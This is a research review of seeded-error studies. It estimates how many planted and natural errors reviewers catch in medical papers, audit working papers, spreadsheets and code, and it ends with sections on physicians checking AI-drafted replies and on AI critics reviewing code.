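Planting errors is the obvious choice when only one person reviews each document, as often happens with approvals. It also works when that person misses nearly every error, because the researcher still knows which errors were planted.

A single short document rarely contains enough errors for an estimate, so it is better to combine many documents. Suppose the library plants one error in each of 50 memos. Its reviewers catch 20 of the planted errors, or 40%, and find 12 natural ones. This suggests that the memos had about 30 natural errors, of which about 18 remain. The 95% interval for the detection rate is 28% to 54%, which corresponds to a total of between 22 and 43 natural errors, and chance variation in how many natural errors the reviewers find widens that range further. The estimate can help the library decide whether it needs a better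 review process, but it doesn't show which memos contain the remaining errors.

Overlap is more useful when several people are already reading the same document, such as a contract that four lawyers are checking, or when nobody can safely alter it. The lawyers have to work separately and hand in their lists before they discuss anything. If they share notes, their lists will overlap more, and the estimate of missed errors will be too low. Two runs of the same AI model are a poor substitute for two reviewers, because they are likely to miss many of the same errors.

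Someone also has to clean up the lists. Reviewers may describe the same error in different words or point to different places where it appears. In the NASA experiments, two people merged these duplicates. False alarms must also be removed because they often appear on only one list and make the estimate too high. In the earlier example with 20 and 15 errors and 10 in common, suppose 5 of the first reviewer's 20 were false alarms. Removing them lowers the estimate from 30 to 15 × 15/10, or 22.5.

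Combining the two methods is best when there are enough reviewers, because the researcher can test the overlap formula on the planted errors. Suppose a long report contains 20 planted errors and an unknown number of natural ones, and two reviewers read it separately:

| | Planted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer found | 12 | 18 |
| Second reviewer found | 10 | 15 |
| Both found | 8 | 12 |
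| Different errors found | 14 | 21 |
| Estimate from overlap | 15 | 22.5 |
| True number | 20 | Unknown |

The overlap formula gives an estimate of 15 planted errors when the true number is 20. Its estimate that only one or two natural errors remain undetected is probably too low as well. The two reviewers together caught 14 of the 20 planted errors, or 70%, so the 21 natural errors they found should be about 70% of the total. That puts the total at about 30, with about 9 still undetected.

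With only 20 planted errors, the 95% interval for that 70% is wide (48% to 85%), which implies a total of 25 to 44 natural errors. Even 25 is above the overlap estimate. If the planted errors are reasonably realistic, the researcher should report about 9 remaining errors, with a range of roughly 4 to 23, and treat the overlap estimate as a minimum.

There may be some natural errors that no reviewer can find. If nobody opens the lease that came with the library's budget memo, nobody will notice that the memo's rent figure contradicts it, and the overlap between reviewers' findings won't show that such errors exist. A researcher can check for this by planting a few errors that reviewers can catch only by reading the attachments. If every reviewer misses them, the overlap estimate covers only the errors that can be found by reading the memo alone.

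## Detection rates for scientific manuscripts and financial records

Peer reviewers at medical journals, who advise editors on whether to publish a paper, have rarely detected more than 35% of errors. In the main trials with planted errors, they reported about a third at best. Auditors who checked working files found up to about half, and people who inspected spreadsheets found half or slightly more.

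### Peer reviewers at medical journals

Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer review*, added eight weaknesses to a paper the BMJ had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight, or 25%. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none.

About one in six of these reviewers missed all eight errors, even though all of them had sent in a report and presumably nearly all had read the paper. This matters to anyone who wants to use planted errors to check whether a person has read something.

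The trial also compared reviewers who knew they were in a study with reviewers who didn't. Two of its five groups received the paper under the same conditions, with the authors' names visible and no need to sign the report, but only one knew about the study. Godlee and colleagues found no significant difference between any of the groups, though with only about 44 reports in each, the trial could have missed a modest one. The breast X-ray study did find a large gap between live work and a trial, but cancer was also much rarer in the live work, whereas both groups of BMJ reviewers read the same paper.

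In the same year, William Baxt and colleagues published a test of reviewers for the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. They invented a trial of a migraine treatment, planted 10 major and 13 minor errors in the write-up, and sent it to all of the journal's reviewers. The 200 or so who replied found 34% of the major errors and 23% of the minor ones. Two-thirds of these reviewers did not notice that the paper's results didn't support its conclusions.

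The BMJ's later training trial, with 607 reviewers, is the largest of these studies. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* reports that the reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. Houghton (2022) reports in *Keep calm and carry on* that they found about one of the five minor errors.

Haste doesn't seem to explain these scores. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016) reports that reviews in this trial took just under two hours on average.

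The reviewers differed considerably in how many errors they found. Nearly a quarter of them found one major error or none, according to *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* (2026). Houghton gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper. It would have been about 1.4 if every reviewer had had the same chance of catching each error and catching one had not affected the next. The extra spread implies a correlation (ρ) of roughly 0.12 between one reviewer's results on different errors. The same calculation for the third paper gives 0.08. These are reasonable starting values for planning a study of document review without data of one's own, though approvers may vary more than trial volunteers.

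Reviewers were best at catching biased randomisation, a flaw in how participants were assigned to treatments. They were especially likely to miss errors in the study's context, such as a poor justification for doing it. A reader can probably recognise bad randomisation from a sentence or two in the methods section, but needs some knowledge of earlier work to judge whether a study was needed.

*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) describes a trial that altered published papers, removing the authors' names and changing the titles. Some reviewers found the originals anyway. A few of them assumed the papers must be good because a journal had published them, while others realised that someone had corrupted the papers and looked harder for errors. In a similar trial with financial records, a director given an altered copy of last year's budget memo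 could also find the original if they had access to it.

Some reviewers also dropped out. Those who reviewed only the first paper found an average of 2.11 major errors in it, compared with 2.67 for those who continued. The averages for the second and third papers therefore come from a somewhat better group of reviewers than the average for the first.

Counting errors was a fairly dependable way to score a review. Two researchers scored every report separately, and their error counts had a correlation of 0.91. When pairs of editors rated the overall quality of the same reports, their ratings had a correlation of only 0.65.

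### How little training helped

Between the first and second papers, one group of BMJ reviewers attended a one-day workshop and another worked through a package of exercises at home. On the second paper, the workshop group found an average of 2.96 of the nine major errors, the home-study group 3.14, and untrained reviewers 2.13. On the third paper, about six months later, the averages were 3.18, 3.37 and 2.71 respectively.

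Whether the benefit lasted depends on the analysis. Schroter and colleagues compared each trained group with the untrained one, adjusting for the reviewers' first scores and for the number of comparisons, and found no significant difference by the third paper. Cochrane's 2023 review, *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, pooled all the trained reviewers. They found 3.25 errors on average and the untrained reviewers 2.7, a difference of 0.55 (95% interval 0.20 to 0.90). Cochrane rates this evidence as low-certainty. Even if the difference is real, it amounts to catching 36% of the errors instead of 30%.

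Training also made reviewers more likely to recommend rejecting the papers. For the second paper, 92% of the home-study group and 84% of the workshop group did so, compared with 76% of the untrained reviewers. The papers were bad enough to deserve rejection, but nobody received a clean copy, so the trial can't show whether training made reviewers better at recognising errors or just more willing to object.

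### Reviewers who stop listing

The main objection to all these figures is that a low count may come from reviewers who stopped listing errors. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, did so when she reviewed the BMJ's eight-error paper, and wrote to Times Higher Education about it. She suspects that many others did the same, and points out that the journal never asked her for a longer list. In her view, the BMJ's staff treated peer review as a technical job of spotting errors rather than a matter of interpretation and judgement. Schroter and colleagues accept that some reviewers in the training trial may also have stopped once they had enough to condemn a paper.

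Reviewers who recommended rejection reported more errors than the rest. If stopping early were the main reason for the low scores, they should have reported fewer, since only they had a reason to stop. In the training trial, over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper mentioned its biased randomisation, compared with under 40% of those who didn't reject it. In Baxt's trial, reviewers who recommended rejection reported 39% of the major errors, those who wanted revisions 30%, and those who would have accepted the paper 17%.

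These comparisons don't refute Greenhalgh. Reviewers reject a paper because they have found serious flaws in it, so those who reject would probably list more flaws even if every one of them had stopped early. But the comparisons do show that many low scores have nothing to do with stopping early, because a reviewer who wants a paper revised has every reason to report what is wrong with it.

Baxt's figures give a rough idea of how much the objection could explain. The 82 reviewers who recommended acceptance or revision reported 27% of the major errors. If the 117 who recommended rejection had noticed twice as many major errors as they listed, the overall rate would rise from 34% to 57%, but reviewers would still have missed more than two in five.

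A 2016 trial largely avoids the problem because most of its reviewers recommended accepting the paper. Kanu Okike and colleagues wrote a fake study of communication during surgery, planted five subtle errors in it, and had 119 reviewers for an orthopaedics journal assess it. In an interview for Retraction Watch's *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors’ identities* (2016), Okike said the reviewers found fewer than one of the five errors on average.

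Okike gave a different reason the count might be too low. The researchers had made the errors subtle so that the paper would still seem good, and reviewers may have concentrated on larger issues. A reviewer who notices a wrong digit in a table may not think it worth reporting to the editor.

A researcher can deal with both problems by waiting until each reviewer has submitted a report and then, before revealing anything, asking whether they noticed any other errors, however small. The answers need a separate score because the question may prompt reviewers to reread the document. It also helps to report separate detection rates for reviewers who approved the document and those who rejected it.

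### Famous authors and welcome results

Okike's trial mainly tested whether reviewers favour well-known authors. The supposed authors were two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. Of the 119 reviewers, 62 saw their names and 57 did not. HealthDay (2016), a medical news service, reports that 87% of those who saw the names recommended acceptance, compared with 68% of those who didn't.

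According to the trial's entry on MedPath, a website that lists clinical trials, the researchers also expected reviewers to catch fewer errors when they could see the names. That didn't happen, but both groups caught so few errors that seeing the names could hardly have lowered the number. A document with more noticeable errors might give a different result.

Godlee and colleagues had found the opposite effect on the verdict, with BMJ reviewers more likely to recommend rejection when they could see the authors' names. The paper they sent reviewers had real authors who weren't chosen for their fame, which may explain the difference. Seeing the names didn't affect how many errors reviewers caught in that trial either.

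A paper's result can affect how many errors reviewers catch. Emerson, Warme and colleagues sent 210 reviewers at two orthopaedics journals one of two versions of a paper, identical except that one reported a positive finding and the other reported no difference between treatments. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary by the European Association of Science Editors, reports that reviewers detected an average of 0.41 errors in the positive version and 0.85 in the no-difference version.

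This is worth testing with approvers. A director hoping for a larger budget may be less critical of a memo that recommends it than of one that recommends cuts. If all the test documents recommend what the approver wants, the measured detection rate may be lower than the approver's rate on other documents.

### A comparison with natural errors

These trials all used planted errors, but in another experiment people searched a published report of a clinical trial for errors that were already there. The participants, who ranged from medical students to professors, looked for discrepancies, meaning pairs of statements or figures that couldn't both be true. Together they found 39, but the average participant found fewer than two, or 4.7% of the total, and 62% found none. People who spent longer on the task found slightly more.

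This rate is much lower than any from the planted-error trials, even though the participants knew exactly what they were looking for. It isn't directly comparable, because a discrepancy counted if anyone in the group had spotted it, so the total included many that were very hard to see. Researchers usually plant errors they expect a good reviewer to catch. The gap is still a reason to be careful about applying a 30% rate to the natural errors in a document.

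### Auditors' working papers

Auditors record their tests of a company's accounts in working papers, which colleagues then review. The reviewers, from lowest to highest rank, are staff auditors, seniors and managers. Accounting researchers have planted errors in sets of working papers to see which reviewers find which errors.

Seeded-error studies of financial records usually divide the errors into two kinds. Gold, Gronewold and Salterio (2010), in *The Impact of Error-Management Climate, Error Type and Error Originator*, define mechanical errors as miscalculations, or figures copied incorrectly from elsewhere in the file. Conceptual errors involve using the wrong procedure, or misreading a result and therefore failing to do further work. Suppose an auditor writes to 20 customers to confirm what they owe. Recording a reply of £54,000 as £45,000 would be a mechanical error. Accepting the company's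 figures even though six customers dispute them would be a conceptual error.

In 1994 Robert Ramsay found that audit seniors were better at catching mechanical errors and managers were better at catching conceptual ones. Harding and Trotman (1999), in *Hierarchical Differences in Audit Workpaper Review Performance*, found the same pattern one rank lower, with staff auditors catching more mechanical errors than seniors but fewer conceptual ones. With each promotion, reviewers seem to pay more attention to whether the work makes sense and less to whether the numbers are right.

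The choice of errors can therefore determine which reviewers look good. If a study of the library's budget memo planted only arithmetic and copying errors, a finance assistant might well outscore the director.

Harding and Trotman also combined the results of people who had reviewed the papers separately, and found that a staff auditor and a senior together did better than two seniors or two staff auditors. Suppose a set of papers contains equal numbers of mechanical and conceptual errors. A junior reviewer catches 60% of the mechanical errors and 20% of the conceptual ones, and a senior colleague does the reverse, so each catches 40% overall. If catches are independent, two reviewers of the same rank will together find 60%, because they tend to miss the same kind of error, while one of each rank will find 68%. In this example, adding a second reviewer of the same rank gains 20 percentage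 points, and choosing one of a different rank gains another 8.

Audit reviewers who looked for only one kind of error were significantly less accurate than those who looked for everything, according to Bamber and Ramsay's *An Investigation of the Effects of Specialization in Audit Workpaper Review* (1997). Auditing guides had recommended telling each rank to look only for the errors it is good at finding. In the study, 35 managers and 39 seniors reviewed a realistic set of papers, with half assigned one kind of error and half assigned all of them. The specialised reviewers also took longer, according to *Research Summary 13* (2001), Bamber and Ramsay's later account of a study with the same numbers of managers and seniors. One possible explanation for these results is that checking a figure helps a reviewer understand the reasoning that depends on it.

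Industry experience also affects error detection. *Error detection by industry-specialized teams during sequential audit review* (Owhoso, Messier and Lynch, 2002) tested auditors on audit papers from their own industry and from another one. Seniors and managers each caught errors that the other missed when working in their own industry, but neither group was effective outside it.

Owhoso and colleagues also compared real teams of a senior and a manager with the combined lists of errors caught by seniors and managers who had worked alone. Even in their own industry, the teams caught fewer mechanical errors than were on the combined lists. The second reviewer may rely on the first to have checked the arithmetic. An organisation that requires two signatures should therefore test the two people working together as they normally do, because testing them separately and combining their catches could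 make the process look better than it is.

Gold and colleagues report that auditors in earlier experiments rarely caught more than 50% of the planted errors, even in highly simplified settings. The rate was below 50% in the more realistic experiment by Owhoso and colleagues, but matching reviewers to errors made a large difference, with industry specialists catching 75% of the errors common in their industry.

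Auditors may also notice errors without reporting them. Gold and colleagues gave more than 190 auditors in Germany a hypothetical case in which an auditor discovers an error after the review. The auditors were more willing to report their own error than a colleague's, and more willing in an office that treats mistakes as something to learn from than in one that blames people. Both effects appeared only for mechanical errors. The experiment measured willingness to report, so real behaviour may differ. Still, a researcher who gets a low detection rate should consider whether reviewers were reluctant to embarrass the document's writer.

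### Easy errors that distract or alert

A manager who has manipulated the accounts might plant obvious errors elsewhere to distract the auditors. *Managing Audits to Manage Earnings* (Luippold, 2009) tested whether this works.

Auditors examined financial statements containing a deliberate error that allowed the company to meet its profit target. The company's management had told some auditors that other parts of the accounts were risky. Those parts contained easy-to-find errors in some versions and were correct in others.

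Auditors whom management had directed to accounts without errors were unlikely to find the important error. Those directed to accounts with easy errors were the most accurate. An auditor who finds nothing wrong in a supposedly risky area may conclude that the rest is probably fine too, while one who finds a few mistakes there has a reason to look harder everywhere. Luippold had considered beforehand that easy errors might either prompt this wider search or use up the time auditors needed to find the important error.

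In a seeded-error study, one planted error can change the detection rate for another. Suppose a researcher puts a glaring mistake on page 1 of a memo to check that the director is reading, and a subtle one on page 4 to measure how carefully. The first mistake may make the director read more carefully, which would raise the detection rate for the second above its usual level. Putting the two errors in separate documents is safer.

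### Spreadsheets

In the 1990s Dennis Galletta and colleagues asked 113 MBA students to find eight errors planted in a one-page spreadsheet. The students found about half. Those who read it on paper did better than those who read it on a screen.

Raymond Panko published a similar experiment in 1999, in which 60 students inspected a spreadsheet alone and then met in groups of three to go over it again. The students caught 63% of the planted errors individually and 83% in groups. The meetings only pooled errors that members had already found.

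If each person had independently had a 63% chance of catching each error, three people together would have found 95% of the errors. The groups found fewer because some errors were hard for everyone. Such errors also make capture-recapture estimates too low, and because of them, adding reviewers usually helps less than it would if reviewers missed errors independently.

### Comparing a result with these rates

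A comparison of these studies should start with what the reviewers thought their task was. The students inspecting spreadsheets only had to find errors, while peer reviewers had to advise an editor, and listing errors was just one part of that. A director approving a budget memo is closer to the peer reviewer, because the director has to make a decision and hasn't been asked for a list of mistakes. But a peer reviewer also has to write a report, which gives them more occasion to mention a small error than someone who only has to sign.

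The difficulty of the errors probably matters even more. Medical reviewers caught fewer than 20% of the errors in one trial and 34% of the major errors in another, and the researchers' choice of errors could easily account for the gap. The published rates are therefore too rough to show that a reviewer who catches 40% is better than average, but they are more useful for recognising a surprising result. It is ordinary for a group of approvers to catch 30% of the errors planted in a set of long documents. If they catch 95%, the errors were probably too easy or someone revealed the test. If they catch 2%, they may not be reading, but a calibration group should read the same documents before anyone concludes this.

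| Domain and study | Reviewers | Errors planted | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical paper, Godlee and colleagues | 221 BMJ reviewers | 8 | 25% |
| Medical paper, Baxt and colleagues | About 200 reviewers for an emergency medicine journal | 10 major, 13 minor | 34% of major, 23% of minor |
| Medical papers, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* | 607 BMJ reviewers at the start, fewer for each later paper | 9 major, 5 minor in each of three papers | 29% to 33% of major, about 20% of minor |
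| Medical paper, Okike and colleagues | 119 reviewers for an orthopaedics journal | 5, all subtle | Under 20% |
| Audit working papers, several experiments summarised by Gold and colleagues | Mostly audit seniors and managers | Mechanical and conceptual, number varies | Rarely above 50% |
| Audit working papers, Owhoso and colleagues | Seniors and managers specialising in an industry | Mechanical and conceptual | Under 50% overall, 75% of errors common in the specialists' industry |
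| Spreadsheet, Galletta and colleagues | 113 MBA students | 8 | About 50% |
| Spreadsheet, Panko | 60 students | Several in one spreadsheet | 63% alone, 83% in groups of three |

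## Detection rates for code

Programmers have caught between 3% and about two-thirds of the faults planted in code, depending largely on the kind of fault and what researchers asked them to look for.

In the best-known early experiment, published in 1987, Victor Basili and Richard Selby had 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students search small programs with known faults. Each person tried three methods: reading the code without running it, testing the program against its specification, and testing with the aim of running every statement. On average they found about half the faults, and the professionals found more by reading than by either kind of testing. But the readers worked out what each piece of code did and compared it with the specification, which is far more than most people do before approving a change.

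In 1995 Adam Porter, Lawrence Votta and Basili compared ways of reading software specifications, using 48 graduate students in teams of three. Some students had no guidance, some had a checklist, and others had a procedure for finding one class of fault. The students with a checklist did no better than those with no guidance. The students with procedures found about a third more faults than the rest, and were no worse at finding faults their procedure didn't cover.

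### Telling reviewers what to look for

In 2013 Anne Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review the security of a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. Nobody found all seven, and more experienced developers didn't necessarily do better. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so part of the difference between developers was probably how readily they reported a possible flaw.

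Those developers knew they were looking for security problems. In the online experiment reported in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues told 146 participants only that the research was about improving code review. The participants, most of whom worked in software, reviewed about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays.

Eighty of the reviewers received code that allowed SQL injection, a textbook vulnerability in which an attacker types database commands into an input field, and 65% of them found the flaw. The other 66 received code that failed to reject negative quantities, and only 21% noticed. Both flaws come from not checking what a user enters.

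The researchers then warned everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. The second look helped 13 of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection find it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the quantity problem. Eight people said they had mistaken another planted bug for the vulnerability.

In a later experiment, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022, *Less is More*) told some reviewers from the start to consider security. The 150 participants, mostly software engineers, reviewed 160 lines of code for registering users. The code had two vulnerabilities: it wrote unencrypted passwords to an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, which attackers have long been able to break.

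| Instruction | Reviewers | Found the password leak | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Review it for security | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Review it for security, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Review it for security, with 7 items chosen to suit this code | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Braz and colleagues describe instructed reviewers as eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure compares odds. The average detection rate for the two vulnerabilities rose from 12% to 54%, or about four and a half times the original rate. Even the short checklist, which pointed to exactly the right problems, made no significant difference beyond the instruction itself.

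The instruction directed reviewers' attention but didn't give them knowledge they didn't already have. Uninstructed reviewers who missed the password leak most often said they had been concentrating on something else. Instructed reviewers who missed the use of MD5 mostly said they lacked the knowledge or experience to spot it.

The experiment couldn't show whether the instruction made reviewers miss other faults or raise more false alarms. The researchers had tried to remove every other fault from the code, and no reviewer received a clean copy. In the audit experiments, reviewers who looked for only one kind of error were less accurate than those who looked for everything.

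An approver who is simply asked to approve a change is in much the same position as the 33 uninstructed reviewers. If that approver misses a password leak, the miss is almost no evidence that they didn't read the code, because 32 of those 33 reviewers missed it too. A researcher who wants to measure ordinary approval should therefore send the request in its usual wording. Adding "please check this for security" might improve the process, but the study would then measure a different task.

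### Bugs inserted into ChatGPT's code

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI used planted bugs to compare people with AI critics, which are models that point out problems in another model's work. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors tried each bug on an AI critic and were supposed to use only bugs that it missed at least once in three attempts.

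Other contractors then reviewed the code. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each example, and could run the code and consult manuals. They still caught far fewer bugs than ChatGPT or CriticGPT, a model trained for the task, although the paper shows the rates only in a bar chart. Choosing bugs that an AI critic sometimes missed should, if anything, have made the test harder for the AI systems. However, CriticGPT had trained on bugs that people inserted in the same way.

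McAleese and colleagues thought the contractors scored low mainly because they made fewer comments. The next reason was that they didn't know some of the specialised software libraries, and some bugs were also hard to find. The AI critics had higher detection rates, but they also raised more trivial complaints and reported more bugs that didn't exist.

The inserted bugs were also harder for people to find than a set of natural bugs in ChatGPT's code. But the natural set included only bugs that a person had already caught, so they would tend to be easy to find.

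AI reviewers have changed considerably since then. OpenAI later described CriticGPT as designed for simpler tasks and unsuitable for practical use. OpenAI's newer code reviewer can access the whole program and run it.

### Recent studies of people reviewing AI-written code

Very few studies from 2025 and 2026 report how many known faults people catch in AI-written code. Several others planted faults but measured something else.

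*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files, each about 77 lines long, with up to ten minutes per file. The researchers planted faults in the files and labelled some passages as AI-generated, although people had written all of the original code. Reviewers spent longer looking at labelled passages, up to 60% longer in more complex code, but their eye movements suggested that they were no more thorough. The researchers didn't score how many faults anyone found, and told the participants so.

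*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) used code with up to four planted bugs to test whether the author's job title or use of AI affected reviewers' ratings. In a much larger classroom study, *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues planted bugs in AI-written solutions for 917 programming students. Failing tests told the students that the code was wrong, so the study measured how they repaired bugs, not whether they would have noticed them.

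The closest thing to a detection rate comes from *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), which observed 14 developers programming with AI. Only two of them (14%, with a 95% interval of 4% to 40%) caught security problems that their task hadn't mentioned. One noticed that any user could edit another user's profile. The other asked the AI system whether there were further security concerns, and it raised one the developer hadn't thought of. The problems were natural errors in the AI system's code, so the developers didn't all face the same ones.

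Knowing that a machine wrote the code may help. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2024 laboratory study of 28 developers, who searched and checked more, and repaired the code better, when they knew a machine had written it. This somewhat conflicts with the eye-tracking result, though repairing code is a different task from reviewing it.

For now, anyone testing people who approve AI-written code has to rely mostly on detection rates from human-written code. The AI reviewers in Mahmud's comparison found AI-written bugs harder to spot than simple planted ones. If people do too, those rates may be too high.

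### How code differs from prose

Automatic tests usually remove some faults from software before a person reviews it. If the tests catch 80 of 100 faults and a reviewer catches 40% of the other 20, the whole process catches 88 faults, but the reviewer finds only 8 of them. Planting a fault that the tests would have caught is a poor way to measure that reviewer's usual work, so researchers should run the organisation's own tests on the altered code and use only faults that the tests miss. In their 2022 experiment, Braz and colleagues told reviewers to assume that the code compiled and passed its tests.

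A code change can also be too large to read. Khojah and colleagues allowed ten minutes for about 77 lines, and at that pace a change of 2,000 lines would take more than four hours. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that a change's size and how widely it is spread through the program affect how many defects reviewers find. Developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said AI had made reviewing more burdensome, partly by increasing the number and size of changes.

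Human reviewers seem to be commenting less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects for AI research and development. By June 2026, reviewers were making 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had made on changes in early 2024. The rate for other changes had also fallen, to 46% of the early 2024 level, so AI-written code can't be the whole explanation. Better code would also attract fewer comments. Still, the published detection rates come mostly from changes of under 200 lines, and applying them to much larger changes would be unwise.

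A major advantage of code for a seeded-error study is that a researcher can often prove a planted fault is a fault by writing a test that passes on the original program and fails on the altered one. Pădurean and colleagues automated this. They had an AI model write five faulty versions of a correct solution and used the first one that compiled but failed the tests. If the organisation's own tests miss the planted fault, the researcher can write a new test that exposes it and hide that test from the reviewer.

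Some faults need a different kind of proof. Code that uses MD5 can do everything its users expect even though an attacker could break it. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted other bugs that were wrong only by the conventions of a profession, such as calculating part of an insurance premium with a fixed 365-day year. To show that such code is wrong, the researcher needs a written specification or an expert, as with a memo.

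### Two layers of review

Many organisations have a second reviewer, human or AI, to catch what the first one misses. If the first misses a share m₁ of faults, the second misses a share m₂, and the two are independent, the chance that a fault escapes both is

m₁ × m₂

If the first reviewer catches 60% of faults and the second catches 40%, a fault has a 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% chance of escaping both. With only the first reviewer, the chance would be 40%.

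As with Panko's spreadsheet groups, two reviewers usually miss more faults than the average miss rate would suggest, because some faults are hard for everyone. In the 2021 experiment by Braz and colleagues, reviewers missed the SQL injection 35% of the time and the quantity problem 79% of the time, an average of 57%. Based on that average, 0.57 × 0.57 = 32% of such faults would get past two reviewers. Calculating each fault separately gives 12% for the SQL injection and 62% for the quantity problem, or 37% on average.

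Even that assumes that two people's results are independent for any one fault. In the same experiment, the results of the second look were not independent of the first. Of the people who had missed the SQL injection the first time, 54% missed it again, and for the quantity problem the figure was 87%. Both are higher than the first-time rates, even though these people now knew there was a vulnerability to find. This is an extreme case because the same person did both reviews, and a different second reviewer would probably do better.

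To allow for shared blind spots, m₂ has to be the second reviewer's miss rate on the faults that the first reviewer missed. Suppose the second reviewer in the 60% and 40% example catches only 15% of those faults. Out of 100 faults, the first reviewer misses 40 and both reviewers miss 34, compared with 24 if their misses were independent.

Reviewers can also miss the same bugs because they lack the same information, such as how insurers count days. AI reviewers in *The Specification as Quality Gate* caught anywhere from none to all of the planted bugs, depending on the reviewer's model family and how much specialist knowledge a bug required.

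In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that AI agents should replace most human review because people tend to approve AI-written code without real scrutiny. The paper contains no new experiment, and that claim is hard to check because few studies count the errors reviewers catch. Monperrus acknowledges that an AI model may miss the same faults when reviewing code as when writing it, and suggests using several different models.

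Code that appears to get a second layer of review may not get one. Agarwal and colleagues found that for 40.1% of the agent-written changes they studied on GitHub, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had requested it. Reviewers may also check less carefully because they expect someone else to do it. One developer who missed the MD5 problem in the 2022 experiment had assumed there would be a separate security assessment.

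Showing a person the AI system's findings before they start reviewing also makes the two layers less independent. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) planted problems in six programs and compared 72 reviews, some of which started from an AI-generated review. People who started from the AI review found more low-severity problems, but the difference for serious ones wasn't significant. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) adds that the AI reviews didn't save time or make the reviewers more confident.

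Review layers that look for different things can catch more errors than a calculation that treats them as independent would predict. On 240 proposed changes, ChatGPT-4 and human reviewers found largely different problems. ChatGPT-4 raised only 10% of the problems that the human reviewers had raised, but about 40% of its additional comments were worthwhile, according to *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026).

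Testing the layers together is therefore better, as with audit teams. This requires many planted faults, because only those that the first layer misses reach the second. If the first reviewer catches 60 of 100 planted faults and the second catches 6 of the other 40, the 95% interval for the second reviewer's rate on those faults is 7% to 29%.

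## Detection rates for people checking AI drafts and for AI reviewers

In a 2025 trial, physicians who checked AI-drafted replies to patients corrected only about a third of the faulty ones. The best AI reviewers catch roughly 60% to 80% of the errors that researchers plant in scientific papers. They do much worse at catching omissions and false claims that they can only detect by opening another document.

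### Physicians and AI-drafted replies

In a trial that Biro and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine*, 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies that they could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the average physician missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts and that only one physician corrected all four.

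Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians missed any given error. Seven to nine (35% to 45%) sent a given faulty draft without editing it, so at least four others edited that draft but left the error in place. An edit therefore does not always show that the reviewer checked the draft carefully.

The detection rate of about 33% is imprecise because the trial had only 20 physicians. If the correlation between one physician's results on different drafts is 0.2, the 95% interval runs from about 21% to 48%. The trial also had no calibration group, so it can't show whether the physicians who missed an error had read the draft properly.

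More than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, which is probably a much higher share than in ordinary use. Because of the prevalence effect, physicians may miss even more errors in their daily work. But they may also take more care when a real patient is waiting for the answer.

In a survey, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, 75% that they were safe to use and 70% that they were accurate. The opinions of people who approve AI drafts are a poor substitute for measuring which errors they catch.

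### Professionals given wrong advice

In other trials, the professional made a judgement and an AI system offered a suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives these results:

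| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column slightly understates how often radiologists noticed a problem, because a radiologist who rejected the suggestion but chose a different wrong rating counts as a failure. These figures also don't show how well the radiologists would have done without a suggestion.

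Training doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial where physicians with AI training could choose whether to consult an AI system. Some received advice containing errors and others received error-free advice. The physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9%, and those with faulty advice scored 14 percentage points lower, according to the newsletter AI-Rx. Both groups had AI advice, so the gap measures the effect of the errors in it, although the newsletter attributes the gap to AI exposure.

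A trial can show whether wrong advice is worse than none only if some participants work without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy well below baseline. The harm was milder in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, where AI suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the benefit.

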